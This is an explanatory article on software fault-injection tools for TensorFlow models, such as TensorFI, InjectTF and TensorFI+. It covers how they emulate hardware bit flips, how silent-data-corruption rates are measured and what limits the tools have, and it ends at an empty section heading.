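# Software fault-injection tools for TensorFlow models and their limits in emulating hardware faults

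## What is a hardware fault, and what does fault injection measure?

A hardware fault is a defect or disturbance in a chip that makes it store or compute a wrong value. Fault injection means causing such an error on purpose and comparing the outcome with that of an error-free run. Engineers have long used it to test circuits and ordinary programs, and researchers built injectors for neural networks as these networks moved into cars and aircraft. One family of injectors, TensorFI, changes values inside models written with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

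*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) defines a failure as an incident in which a service departs from correct service, and a fault as the root cause of a failure. Many faults never cause a failure, and fault injection measures how many do.

### Transient and permanent faults

A transient fault corrupts a value once and leaves the hardware undamaged. Radiation is a leading cause. Neutrons from the atmosphere constantly pass through electronics, and occasionally one disturbs a transistor. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, describe two ways this can lead to an error. The strike may flip a bit in memory, or it may send a brief current spike through a logic circuit, which causes an error only if a storage element captures it. Engineers call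 the result a soft error. The wrong value stays until something overwrites it, so a flipped bit in a stored model parameter can affect many predictions in a row.

A permanent fault is lasting damage. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty graphics processors (GPUs) in language-model training, lists three origins: manufacturing defects that escape testing, latent defects that become active early in a chip's life, and wear-out. The same defect may corrupt results continuously or only occasionally, depending on operating conditions. Simulators usually model it as a "stuck-at" fault, in which one bit or wire stays at 0, or at 1, regardless of the correct value. A bit stuck at 0 therefore causes an error only when the correct value is 1. Tung, Huang and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA used this model in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), partly because commercial simulation engines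 generally do not support models of short circuits and small delays, which they acknowledge are more accurate.

Hardware faults are rare on a single chip but not in a large cluster. Tung and colleagues cite reports that silent data corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3, and that Google encountered it every week or two while training Gemini.

### What a TensorFlow model computes

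A neural network performs a sequence of computations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A colour photograph, for example, enters as a tensor of height by width by three colour channels. Each computation is called an operator, such as addition, matrix multiplication or convolution. A convolution slides a small grid of numbers across the image and sums the products at each position. A layer combines operators with their weights, which are numbers the model learned in training. Running the trained model on a new input is called inference.

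TensorFI injects faults only during inference. In *Fault Injection for TensorFlow Applications* (2022), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues argue that training usually happens once and developers can check its result, whereas inference repeats for every input, which gives faults far more chances to occur. This argument applies better to a car's vision model than to a language model trained on thousands of GPUs, the case *LLM-PRISM* is concerned with.

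TensorFlow 1 and TensorFlow 2 run models differently, which determines where a tool can inject faults. In TensorFlow 1, the programmer first builds a graph whose nodes are operators, with tensors flowing between them. Data enters through "placeholder" nodes, and the graph cannot change once it is built. TensorFlow 2 by default executes each operation as soon as Python reaches it (eager execution), and programmers mostly assemble models from ready-made layers in the Keras interface. A programmer can still have TensorFlow 2 turn a Python function into a graph, which can then run without Python, for example on a phone or an embedded device, as *Introduction to graphs and tf.function* explains.

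In both generations, Python is only the top layer. Compiled C and C++ code does most of the arithmetic, and the processor's instructions and circuits lie below that.

### How one bit can change a prediction

A weight of 0.5 stored as a 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits, which set the scale, and 23 fraction bits. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. The next operator multiplies this huge number by an input and adds the product to a sum, whose other terms no longer matter. If the sum is positive and feeds the score for "cat", the classifier will answer "cat" to almost any picture.

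The model can also absorb an error before it changes the answer. A common operator called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so even an enormous negative error becomes zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image. A classifier's answer depends only on which score is highest, so the scores can shift a good deal without changing it. The effect of a fault therefore depends heavily on which bit it hits. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues treat it as known that a fault in the lowest fraction bit almost never causes a critical failure, and that one in the highest exponent bit is extremely likely to.

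### Masked, silent or detected

The experimenter judges a fault's effect by comparing the faulty run with a golden run, which uses the same model and input but has no fault. If the outputs agree, the fault was masked. If the program finishes with a different output and no warning, the result is silent data corruption (SDC). If the program crashes, hangs or raises an error that it cannot correct, the result is a detected unrecoverable error (DUE).

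The golden run is a better reference than the true answer because models make mistakes on fault-free hardware too. The ResNet-50 image classifier in the TensorFI experiments gets its first guess right 77.8% of the time without any fault, so comparing its output with the true answer would wrongly attribute its ordinary errors to hardware faults.

Researchers define silent data corruption (SDC) differently, which makes their SDC rates hard to compare. Tung and colleagues count any difference in the output memory as an SDC. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues divide SDCs into tolerable ones, which change the last layer's numbers but not the classification or detection, and critical ones, which change the classification or detection. Narayanan and colleagues count an SDC for a classifier only when the predicted class is wrong, so their SDCs are closest to the critical kind. For a model that outputs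 a steering angle, they had to choose how large a deviation counts as an SDC, and they tried thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees.

Silent errors get most of the attention because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. A crash is easier to notice, and a watchdog program can restart the system, but that helps little when the system has to respond within microseconds. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that filters detector data for the Belle II physics experiment, and ranks stalls and unreadable output as that network's most consequential failures.

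### Where to inject, and what it costs

Experimenters can introduce the error anywhere from the physical chip up to the model's own variables.

| Level | What the experimenter disturbs | What the experiment requires |
|---|---|---|
| Particle beam | The whole physical chip | The chip and time at a neutron facility |
| Gate level and register-transfer level (RTL) | Single gates, wires or registers in a simulated chip | The chip's design description |
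| Microarchitecture | Components such as caches and register files in a simulator | A detailed simulator of that type of processor |
| Instruction | Registers, or the results of machine instructions, while a program runs | The processor and a tool that alters its machine code |
| Application | Weights, or the outputs of operators and layers | The model; no knowledge of the hardware |

A neutron beam reproduces natural faults most closely because it strikes every part of the chip, including parts that no simulator models. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed GPUs to about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with about 13 per square centimetre per hour at sea level. They kept errors below one per thousand program runs so that two strikes would rarely occur in the same run. The experimenter observes only the output, so a beam test cannot show where an error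 began. Beam time is also scarce. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) draws on just over fifteen hours of effective exposure of a single GPU, so its error bars are wide.

Simulating the circuit shows everything but is very slow. RTL describes a chip as registers and the logic between them, which a simulator steps through cycle by cycle, while the gate level describes individual logic gates. The gate-level study by Tung and colleagues took over three million simulator hours, and it ran 63 small test programs on a cut-down GPU, not whole neural networks. For the Belle II network, Sotiropoulos and colleagues calculated that injecting a fault into each of 211,245 signals, one per run, would take about 488 days even with simulations in parallel, so they injected many faults into each run instead. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) found that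 simulating a full chip at RTL took on average 569 times as long as simulating only the block of multipliers that the fault hits.

Emulation can recover some of this speed by configuring an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, to act as the accelerator under test. The emulator in *Late Breaking Result* (2025) ran 217 inferences per second through the whole of ResNet-18, an image classifier, while the software simulator used for comparison completed 5.8 runs per second on just two of the network's layers. Even simulators that model the microarchitecture but not the individual circuits are too slow for neural networks, according to Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*.

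The two upper levels run on real processors. In experiments by Esposito and colleagues, the instruction-level campaigns took around 96 hours and the application-level ones around 3. These times are not directly comparable, because the first ran on a workstation with one consumer GPU and the second on a six-node cluster with data-centre GPUs, but application-level injection is clearly faster. According to *MRFI* (2023), hardware-level error simulation often needs tens to thousands of times the normal execution time, whereas a well-optimised application-level tool adds a negligible amount for a single fault. Application-level tools are fast because they don't model the hardware, so they can't show how a fault in a circuit produces a particular pattern of wrong numbers.

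### The SDC rate and its margin of error

The usual result of a campaign is the SDC rate, the share of injected faults that end in silent data corruption. If 1,000 random injections produce 100 SDCs, the estimate p is 0.10. Another 1,000 would give a slightly different number, and the standard 95% interval expresses by how much:

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.10 and n = 1,000, the square root is about 0.0095, and 1.96 times that is 0.0186. The rate is 10%, plus or minus 1.9 percentage points, or 8.1% to 11.9%. Ten times as many injections would narrow the margin to about 0.6 points, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

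Narayanan and colleagues made 1,000 injections on each of ten inputs, or 10,000 in all, for every model and setting. Their widest error bar is ±3.09 percentage points, which is almost exactly the largest margin the formula can give for 1,000 trials and about three times the largest for 10,000. They therefore appear to have based the bars on 1,000 trials, the more cautious choice. Ten images are a small sample, though, and more injections into the same ten would not show how the model would fare on others.

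The formula is also unreliable when the measured SDC rate is near zero. If 1,000 injections cause no SDC, it gives a margin of error of zero, as if the model could not fail. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020) advises caution with this interval even for fairly large samples. The Wilson interval, an alternative described in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, gives an upper limit of about 0.4% in the same case.

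In *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009), Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues brought statistical calculation to random sampling in this field, where experimenters had injected a random subset of the possible errors without quantifying their confidence in the results. Ruospo and colleagues later showed that the calculation can easily mislead, because a sample large enough to assess a whole model can be too small to identify its weakest layer. They injected all 17,174,144 possible stuck-at faults into the weights of a small classifier, ResNet-20, which took about 37 days, and compared the result with samples. The textbook sample size for a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence is 16,625 faults for the whole network. Spread across the network, that sample put only 27 faults in the first layer, and the average margin for a single layer was 1.57 points. Reducing that average to 0.08 points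 took 207,837 faults, chosen by layer and bit position.

### From an SDC rate to failures per hour

Safety standards limit the rate of failures, measured in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. Narayanan and colleagues motivate their tools with the automotive standard ISO 26262, which they cite as allowing a system at most 10 FIT at its strictest level, ASIL D. That is one failure in 100 million hours, or three or four a year across a million cars that each drive an hour a day. The limit covers only random hardware failures and excludes systematic faults, such as a mistake in the chip's design (Texas Instruments, *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics*, 2020).

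An SDC rate alone cannot show whether a device meets such a limit. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues point out that injection starts from a fault that has already occurred, so it estimates the chance of a failure given a fault. How often faults occur depends on the chip and its surroundings. For radiation, Sotiropoulos and colleagues write the fault rate as the particle flux multiplied by the device's cross-section, which is the effective area in which a particle causes a fault. Measuring the cross-section requires a particle beam. Without a beam measurement, they present their results as a comparison between parts of the design rather than as failure rates in the detector.

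If a model has an SDC rate of 10%, silent corruption contributes 5 FIT on a chip with 50 faults per billion hours and 50 FIT on a chip with 500. The second figure is five times the ASIL D limit, but an application-level injector would report the same 10% for both chips. Multiplying the SDC rate by the chip's fault rate is valid only if the injected faults resemble real ones in kind and location. That assumption is doubtful because the injector contains no model of the hardware.

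## How do TensorFI and similar tools put a fault into a TensorFlow model?

An engineer can inject faults into an ordinary program by replacing a function with one that sometimes returns a wrong result. This is harder in TensorFlow, because a Python program can call the compiled operators but cannot change them. It also cannot replace an addition operator in a finished TensorFlow 1 graph with a faulty one.

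Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020), in *TensorFI*, set three requirements for the tool now known as TensorFI 1. It had to work with any installed copy of TensorFlow, require almost no change to the user's program, and not interfere with the model's normal operation. Narayanan and colleagues later described the simpler designs that these requirements ruled out. One was to build a switch into each operator that makes it return a wrong result on demand. Some injectors for ordinary programs add such switches during compilation, but TensorFlow's operators are already compiled when installed. Rewriting their C++ code would tie the tool to one version of TensorFlow on one platform, and could undo the optimisations that make the operators fast on GPUs. The team also considered intercepting a program's calls to TensorFlow's high-level interface, but the injector would not have worked with some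 libraries that bypass that interface and work on the graph directly.

### TensorFI 1 runs a copy of the graph

TensorFI 1 leaves the original graph unchanged and builds a second one beside it. The user adds one line to the program, and the tool then goes through the finished graph and creates a Python version of every operator, with the same connections, constants and inputs. It has to copy every operator, not just the target, because the target's wrong result must reach the next operator and the original graph has no connection to carry it there. The two graphs share inputs, but no values flow from the copy into the original.

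The tool builds the copy of the graph once, then runs either the original or the copy in full for each prediction. When injection is off, it runs the original graph with its compiled operators. When injection is on, it runs the copy, whose Python operators compute the same results as the originals except where the user has requested a fault.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of two operators. ADD sums two constants, and MUL multiplies the sum by a number supplied through a placeholder. If the constants are 2 and 3 and the placeholder receives 4, the original graph computes (2 + 3) × 4 = 20. In the copy, the user has asked for one bit to be flipped in the output of ADD, which would otherwise be 5.

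As a 32-bit floating-point number, 5 is 1.25 × 2². The eight exponent bits hold 2 + 127 = 129, which is 10000001 in binary. Flipping the bit worth 8 raises the stored exponent from 129 to 137 and so multiplies the number by 2⁸, or 256. ADD now returns 1,280. MUL works correctly on this wrong number and returns 5,120. Other bits would have had quite different effects:

| Bit flipped in the output of ADD | ADD returns | MUL returns |
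|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 5.0000005 | 20.000002 |
| Exponent bit worth 8 | 1,280 | 5,120 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁸ | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Sign bit | −5 | −20 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into an enormous number but shrinks a weight of 5 almost to zero, because that bit is already 1 in every number with a magnitude of 2 or more. The effect also depends on the input. If the placeholder receives 0 instead of 4, MUL returns zero whichever bit flips, and the fault is masked.

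Because of this design, the golden run and the faulty run use different code for the same operators. Their results can differ in the last digits even without a fault, because the two versions may add floating-point numbers in a different order. TensorFI 1 has a setting that runs the copy without faults, and a careful user would first check that its answers match the original graph's.

### Choosing the fault

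The user describes the faults in a short configuration file. For the type of fault, TensorFI 1 offers six settings. If an operator should return the three numbers [2, 5, 7], they have these effects:

| Setting | Effect on the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | [2, 5, 7] |
| Zero | Every number becomes zero | [0, 0, 0] |
| Rand | A random number replaces every number | Three random numbers |
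| Rand-element | A random number replaces one number | [2, random, 7] |
| bitFlip-element | One bit flips in one number | [2, 1280, 7] |
| bitFlip-tensor | One bit flips in every number | [512, 1280, 1792] |

TensorFI picks the bit to flip at random. Its configuration file has separate fields for operators that return a single number (ScalarFaultType) and those that return an array (TensorFaultType). Ops lists the kinds of operator to target, or ALL for every kind. SkipCount sets how many of an operator's first executions to skip, and Seed fixes the random choices so that others can repeat the experiment.

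The remaining field, InjectMode, controls how many operators receive a fault. Suppose a model has three convolutions, three additions and two matrix multiplications. The mode *oneFaultPerRun* picks one of these eight operators, so each prediction has one fault. *dynamicInstance* picks one operator of each kind, which makes three faults. *errorRate* injects a fault into each operator with the probability the user sets in Ops, so a value of 0.25 produces two faults on average. *oneFaultPerRun* suits radiation, because two strikes in one prediction are very unlikely. The sample file that Chen and colleagues print uses *errorRate* with a probability of 1 for all operators, so a user who copies it unchanged will corrupt nearly the whole computation.

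The tool reads the configuration file once, when the program starts, and keeps the settings for the whole campaign. In the example program by Chen and colleagues, the original graph first classifies the test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the program stores the accuracy as the golden result. The program then launches 100 injections across five parallel threads. A user-supplied function compares each faulty result with the golden one, and the program counts any difference above zero as an SDC. Because the example compares accuracies rather than individual predictions, it would miss a fault that corrected one mistake and caused another.

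### TensorFI 2 works on layers

By default, TensorFlow 2 does not build a graph that a tool could copy, so Narayanan and colleagues moved the injection from operators to Keras layers. They considered inserting duplicate layers that inject faults, much as TensorFI 1 duplicates operators, but this would have slowed the model down too much. TensorFI 2 instead changes either a layer's weights or its output, using a different method for each.

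To inject weight faults, the tool reads the weights and biases of the chosen layer, changes some of them and writes them back before the model makes any predictions. (A bias is a learned number that a layer adds to its sums.) The model then runs normally with the changed values. Narayanan and colleagues call this static injection. They ran ten inputs through the model with each set of faulty weights, so the 10,000 results for a given model and setting come from 1,000 separate injections.

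For output faults, the tool has to intervene during the prediction, which the paper calls dynamic injection. It splits the model into two Keras functions. Consider a network that begins with a convolution layer, followed by a max-pooling layer and several others. To corrupt the output of the convolution, TensorFI 2 proceeds as follows:

1. The first function takes the image, computes everything up to and including the convolution, and returns the result as an array.
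2. The tool changes one or more numbers in this array.
3. The second function takes the changed array as the input of the max-pooling layer and computes the rest of the network.

Suppose one patch of the array contains 0.2, 1.5, 0.7 and 0.1. Max pooling should select 1.5. If the tool flips the exponent bit worth 8 in the first number, 0.2 becomes about 0.0008 and the pooling layer still selects 1.5, so the fault doesn't change the result. If the tool flips the highest exponent bit instead, 0.2 becomes about 6.8 × 10³⁷, and the pooling layer passes this number on.

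Injecting faults by layer rather than by operator is less precise. A single Keras layer can perform a convolution, add the biases and apply a ReLU. TensorFI 1 can corrupt the result of any of these operators, whereas TensorFI 2 can change only the layer's final output. If an error makes a number strongly negative before the ReLU, the ReLU sets it to zero. TensorFI 2 inserts the error after the ReLU, so this protection is lost. However, TensorFI 1 cannot inject faults into stored weights.

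TensorFI 2 also lets the user choose how many numbers in an output to change, whereas TensorFI 1 changes either one or all of them. The user can set a given percentage of the numbers to zero, replace a given number of them with random values, or flip one or more bits in each, and can choose the bit position. The random values lie between 0 and 1, so they are never as large as the numbers a flipped exponent bit can produce. A low SDC rate with random replacement therefore does not mean that the model would withstand bit flips.

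### How the choice of target affects the result

Narayanan and colleagues list TensorFI 2 settings that correspond to the three modes of TensorFI 1, but the match is only approximate. Their counterpart to *dynamicInstance* is one fault in every layer, whereas *dynamicInstance* itself injects one fault for each kind of operator. The model with eight operators has three kinds, so *dynamicInstance* causes three faults in it. In ResNet-50, one fault in every layer means 50 faults. A deep model will therefore look fragile under the TensorFI 2 setting partly because it receives more faults.

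In its counterpart to *oneFaultPerRun*, TensorFI 2 picks a layer at random and then a number within that layer. This can bias the result, because a larger layer occupies more memory and radiation is more likely to hit it. *TensorFI2*, a modified version of the tool by the user jonGuti13, gives the layer sizes of a small digit classifier whose first convolution has 800 weights and whose second has 51,200. If the tool picks both layers equally often, it hits any particular weight in the first 64 times as often as one in the second. An experimenter can correct for this by measuring the SDC rate of each layer separately and weighting it by the layer's number of weights.

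To emulate a fault in computation, TensorFI 1 picks an operator at random in its *oneFaultPerRun* mode. A large convolution keeps the chip busy for much longer than a small addition, so a hardware fault is more likely to hit the convolution. TensorFI 1 can't account for this because it has no information about how long an operator runs or how much of the chip it uses.

### What the tools assume

TensorFI 1 and 2 represent a fault only by the wrong values it produces. This approach relies on the assumption that a fault inside an operator or layer changes only its output or, in TensorFI 2, its weights and biases. Narayanan and colleagues therefore present the tools as suitable for software faults as well as hardware faults. The tools treat a programming error and a particle strike as equivalent if both produce the same wrong output.

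They also assume that a fault leaves the model's structure intact, so no operator drops out, runs twice or sends its result to the wrong place. They assume that the input is correct, so the experiments with TensorFI 1 don't inject faults into the operators that load and prepare it. They assume that the model's code has no faults of its own, so experimenters can attribute any difference from the golden run to the injection. Finally, they assume that faults occur only during inference.

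TensorFI 1 also relies on the assumptions that the stored weights are correct and that every fault is transient. TensorFI 2 drops the first assumption. Narayanan and colleagues justify injecting faults into weights mainly by citing Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. They consider weights likely to be affected because programs store them in large blocks, often of more than a megabyte.

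The assumption that only the output changes matters more than the assumptions that inputs are correct and that faults occur only during inference, which just narrow what an experiment covers. Chen and colleagues stress that they assume nothing about *how* an output is wrong. This makes the tool flexible, but the user has to choose an error pattern without a hardware model as a guide. These tools also cannot emulate a fault that crashes the program by corrupting a memory address or a loop counter.

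### InjectTF and InjectTF2

A group from two German universities and Bosch built a similar pair of tools at about the same time, but designed them differently. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (Beyer, Morozov and colleagues, 2020) describes InjectTF for TensorFlow 1 and InjectTF2 for TensorFlow 2.

InjectTF also builds a second graph, but it copies each operator from the original unchanged unless the user has listed its type as a target. It puts each listed operator in a wrapper. The original TensorFlow operator still computes the result, and the wrapper then changes one number in it by setting it to zero, replacing it with a random value or flipping a bit. If the user targets only additions, all the convolutions still run as fast compiled code. This design should avoid most of the slowdown of TensorFI 1, and it doesn't need a faithful Python version of every operator. The choice of targets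 is narrower, however. InjectTF supports addition, subtraction, multiplication and ReLU, though users can extend the list.

A fault in one layer cannot affect the layers before it, so InjectTF2 computes those earlier layers once instead of repeating them for each of thousands of injections. It runs the whole set of test images through the model up to the target layer and stores that layer's outputs. For each injection, it takes the stored outputs, flips a bit in them and computes only the remaining layers. The user can specify the bit or have it chosen at random, but bit flips are the only type of fault InjectTF2 offers.

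This saves a lot of time but can take a lot of memory. Beyer and colleagues warn that the stored values can quickly reach 100 GB. In their experiments, they used 5,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels with VGG16, an image classifier whose first convolution produces 64 numbers for each pixel. That makes about 3.2 million numbers per image, or 12.8 MB at four bytes each, and 64 GB for all 5,000 images. The last layer produces only 1,000 numbers per image, or 20 MB in total. Storing the outputs of the early layers takes the most memory but saves the least time, since almost the whole network still has to run after them. Processing the images in smaller batches would reduce the memory needed at any one time.

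### Do they work on models with branches?

VGG16 is a sequential model in Keras terminology, meaning that every layer takes its input from the layer before it. Many other image classifiers have branches. ResNet, for example, repeatedly sends data along two routes, one through several layers and one that skips them, and adds the two results.

Branches cause trouble for any tool that splits a model in two. Suppose TensorFI 2 injects a fault into a layer on one branch of a ResNet. The second Keras function takes that layer's faulty output and computes onwards until it reaches the addition, where it also needs the other branch's result, which it has not received. Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* that even if the first part of the run computed this result, it is lost by the time the second part starts.

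InjectTF2 supports only sequential models. Beyer and colleagues announced that the next version would support parallel structures, but the project page, mbsa-tud's *InjectTF2*, still lists only sequential models.

Sources disagree about which Keras models TensorFI 2 supports. Narayanan and colleagues designed it to work with all three ways of building one: the sequential interface, which takes a list of layers; the functional interface, which lets the programmer connect layers freely; and subclassing, in which the programmer writes the computation as a Python class. They rejected one design because it would have failed on ResNet. But *TENSORFI+* (Laskar, Rahman and Li, 2022) states that TensorFI 2 can inject faults only into sequential models.

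Narayanan and colleagues built the same small digit classifier with all three interfaces, flipped between 10 and 100 bits in its weights, and found similar SDC rates each time. However, the classifier had no branches, because the sequential interface cannot express them, so the test does not show how the tool handles branched networks. The test also covered only weight faults, which never require the tool to split the model. When they tested faults in layer outputs, they left ResNet out of the tests with multiple faults because bugs in the tool prevented injections into certain layers.

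Laskar and colleagues, by contrast, overstate TensorFI 2's limits. The tool should be able to inject weight faults into a model of any shape, and Narayanan and colleagues report weight-fault results for ResNet-50. Output faults also worked in at least some cases. The same paper reports how long single bit flips in ResNet's layer outputs took, and it gives output-fault results for SqueezeNet, whose building blocks split into two parallel convolutions and rejoin. Most likely, TensorFI 2 can corrupt the output of a layer that all the data passes through, even in a branching model, but not the output of a layer inside a branch. If so, its output-fault results for branching models may cover only some of the layers.

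### How TensorFI+ follows the branches

Laskar and colleagues wrote TensorFI+ to remove this limitation. Before any injection, the tool uses Keras's internal records to work out which layers supply the input of each layer. It then identifies what they call superlayers. These are layers outside any branch, so that everything after a superlayer depends on the earlier part of the network only through that superlayer. Their example has 13 layers:

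```
0 → 1 → 2 ─┬→ 3 ─┬→ 7 → 8 ──┬→ 10 → 11 → 12
           │     └→ 4 ─┐    │
           └→ 5 → 6 ───┴→ 9 ┘
```

Layers 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 are superlayers. A fault in one of them is easy to handle, because its output is all that the rest of the network needs. A fault in layer 6 is harder. Layer 9 needs the outputs of layers 4 and 6, and layer 10 needs those of layers 8 and 9. TensorFI+ deals with it in these steps:

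1. It computes the output of layer 6, flips a bit and stores the faulty result.
2. It finds the nearest superlayers on either side, layers 2 and 10, and stores the correct output of layer 2.
3. It works backwards from layer 10 to find which outputs are missing. Layer 9 requires the stored faulty output of layer 6 and a correct output of layer 4, which the tool computes from layer 2 by way of layer 3. Layer 8 lies on a route that the fault does not touch, so the tool computes its correct output.
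4. It feeds the outputs of layers 8 and 9 into layer 10 and computes the rest of the network from there.

To save time, the tool stores each output it computes. If layers 4 and 7 both use the output of layer 3, for example, it computes layer 3 only once. It also computes a chain of layers in a single call to Keras. After a fault in layer 2, seven layers lie between the fault and layer 10, but the tool needs only four calls.

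Laskar and colleagues ran TensorFI+ on 30 models, 22 of them with branches, and made 3,000 injections in each. They tested branching models much more broadly than Narayanan and colleagues did for TensorFI 2, but they used a narrower fault model, in which every fault was a single flipped bit in a layer's output.

### How much slower the model runs

The published slowdowns for faulty runs are about 78 times for TensorFI 1, 35 for TensorFI 2 and 7.6 for TensorFI+. Each is relative to a different baseline, so the falling figures don't establish a steady improvement.

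| Tool | Average slowdown | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFI 1 | 78 | Extra time, divided by the time of the program with TensorFI 1 installed but injection off |
| TensorFI 2 | 35 | Extra time for output faults, divided by the time of the TensorFlow 2 program |
| TensorFI+ | 7.6 | Total time with one output fault, divided by the time of a fault-free prediction |

TensorFI 1 is slow because it replaces every operator in its copy of the model with a Python version that cannot use TensorFlow's optimised code. Even a single fault therefore slows the whole model. The slowdown figure of 78 is too low, because it is measured against a program with TensorFI 1 installed but inactive, which is already slower than the original. Chen and colleagues timed 50 predictions by a small network, which took 0.06 seconds without TensorFI 1, 0.16 seconds with it installed but inactive, and 13.5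 seconds with injection. Their method gives a slowdown of about 83, but the run with injection took 225 times as long as the original program. Averaged over their 11 models, the times rose from 0.59 to 78.66 seconds, a factor of 133. Narayanan and colleagues reuse the times with injection off in their comparison of the two tools and label them the baseline.

TensorFI 2 has no duplicate graph, and its slowdown varies less across models, between 28 and 40. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that it is more than twice as fast as TensorFI 1. The averages support this, but several of the models differ between the two sets of measurements, and the reported slowdown for VGG and SqueezeNet is larger with TensorFI 2. Weight faults slow the model much less than these figures suggest, because it runs normally after the weights are changed.

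The average for TensorFI+ combines 2.6 for sequential models and 10.4 for branching ones, with a maximum of 18.6 for GoogleNet. Part of its advantage over TensorFI 2 must come from the computers, the way each team measured the time, or details of the code, rather than from superlayers. On VGG16, which has no branches, both tools should do essentially the same work, but a prediction with an output fault took about 0.52 seconds with TensorFI 2 and 0.047 seconds with TensorFI+.

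Even the slowest tool is usable for models of this size. Most of the campaigns by Chen and colleagues took three or four hours for 10,000 injections, and the longest took less than 16. TensorFI 1 needed only 6.25% more memory for the model with the most operations. Still, these slowdowns are much larger than the negligible overhead that *MRFI* gives for a well-optimised application-level tool. They result from how these tools intercept the computation, and changing a few numbers in a tensor need not be slow.

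### Do the tools still work with current software?

None of these projects appears to have kept up with TensorFlow. TensorFI 1 was last changed on 22 May 2021 and TensorFI 2 on 2 March 2022, according to Good First Issue's repository listings, *DependableSystemsLab/TensorFI* and *DependableSystemsLab/TensorFI2*. In December 2025, TensorFI 1 had 14 open issues and TensorFI 2 had 8.

TensorFI's version numbers can mislead new users. The package on PyPI, the standard Python package index, is TensorFI 2.0.0, which is the tool for TensorFlow 1, not TensorFI 2. It is packaged for Python 2, which has been unsupported since 2020. Chen and colleagues used the release numbered 2.0.0 for their TensorFlow 1 experiments. TensorFI 2 is available only from its own repository.

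The TensorFlow 2 tools, TensorFI 2 and TensorFI+, are unlikely to run on a current installation without changes, mainly because of Keras 3. This rewrite of Keras was released in late 2023, and TensorFlow has installed it by default since version 2.16 in 2024. The last recorded change to TensorFI 2 is older than that, and the tool splits models with backend functions from the earlier Keras. TensorFI+ may be even more sensitive to the change because it reads Keras's internal records, which developers can reorganise without notice.

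The modified TensorFI 2 by jonGuti13 ran with TensorFlow and Keras 2.12.0 and Python 3.8.6, so an older installation is the safer choice. Unlike the original, this version lets the user choose the layer for a single weight fault and can inject faults into 8-bit weights. jonGuti13 meant to host these features only until the original project accepted them.

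## What have experiments with these tools found?

Experiments with TensorFI and similar tools have produced silent data corruption (SDC) rates from below 1% to nearly 100%. Much of this spread comes from the faults the experimenters chose rather than from the models. For models that use 32-bit floating-point numbers, the most important factor is which bit flips.

### The bit and the number it belongs to

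The value of a 32-bit floating-point number is

(−1)^S × 2^(E − 127) × 1.F

where S is the sign bit, E is the number stored in the eight exponent bits and F stands for the fraction bits. For 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and every fraction bit is 0. Engineers number the bits from 0, the lowest fraction bit, to 31, the sign.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New E | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 (sign) | 126 | −0.5 |
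| 30 (highest exponent bit) | 254 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 29 (next exponent bit) | 62 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 23 (lowest exponent bit) | 127 | 1 |
| 22 (highest fraction bit) | 126 | 0.75 |
| 0 (lowest fraction bit) | 126 | 0.50000006 |

Only one of the 32 possible bit flips makes 0.5 enormous. Six others shrink it because they change an exponent bit from 1 to 0. The rest either reverse its sign or change it by at most a factor of two.

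Flipping bit 30 turns 0.001 into about 3 × 10³⁵, 1 into infinity, and 1.5 into NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result), but it turns 0 into only 2. Layers that end in a ReLU output many zeros, so flipping even the most dangerous bit is often harmless there.

Greco, Cena and colleagues (2025), in *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model for satellite anomaly detection*, measured the effect of each bit position. They wrote their own TensorFlow injector, modelled on TensorFI, and tested a small network that looks for anomalies in data from an electrical power system. They flipped bits in 10% of the values in every layer's weights and biases. Flips in the fraction bits did almost no harm. The SDC rate peaked at bit 25, probably because the weights are small. A weight of 0.1 has an E of 123, or 01111011, in which bit 25 is 0, so flipping it turns the weight into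 1.6. Bits 26 to 29 are already 1, and flipping any of them makes the weight nearly zero. Flips of bit 30 caused most of the fatal failures, in which values became infinite or NaN. One particle would corrupt far fewer than a tenth of the weights, so the experiment identifies the dangerous bits but doesn't give an SDC rate for radiation.

Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use the dependence on the original number to make campaigns cheaper. For each layer and bit position, their method divides the layer's values into intervals within which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. It then gives each interval a number of injections proportional to

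W √(r(1 − r))

where W is the share of the layer's values in that interval and r is a risk score between 0 and 1. The square root is the one in the formula for the margin of error. It is small when the outcome is almost certain, so the method spends few injections on flips that nearly always or almost never do damage. Compared with an earlier sampling method that ignored the original value, Bires and colleagues needed on average 44.9 times fewer injections for faults in layer outputs and 11.2 times fewer for weight faults.

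### One fault or several

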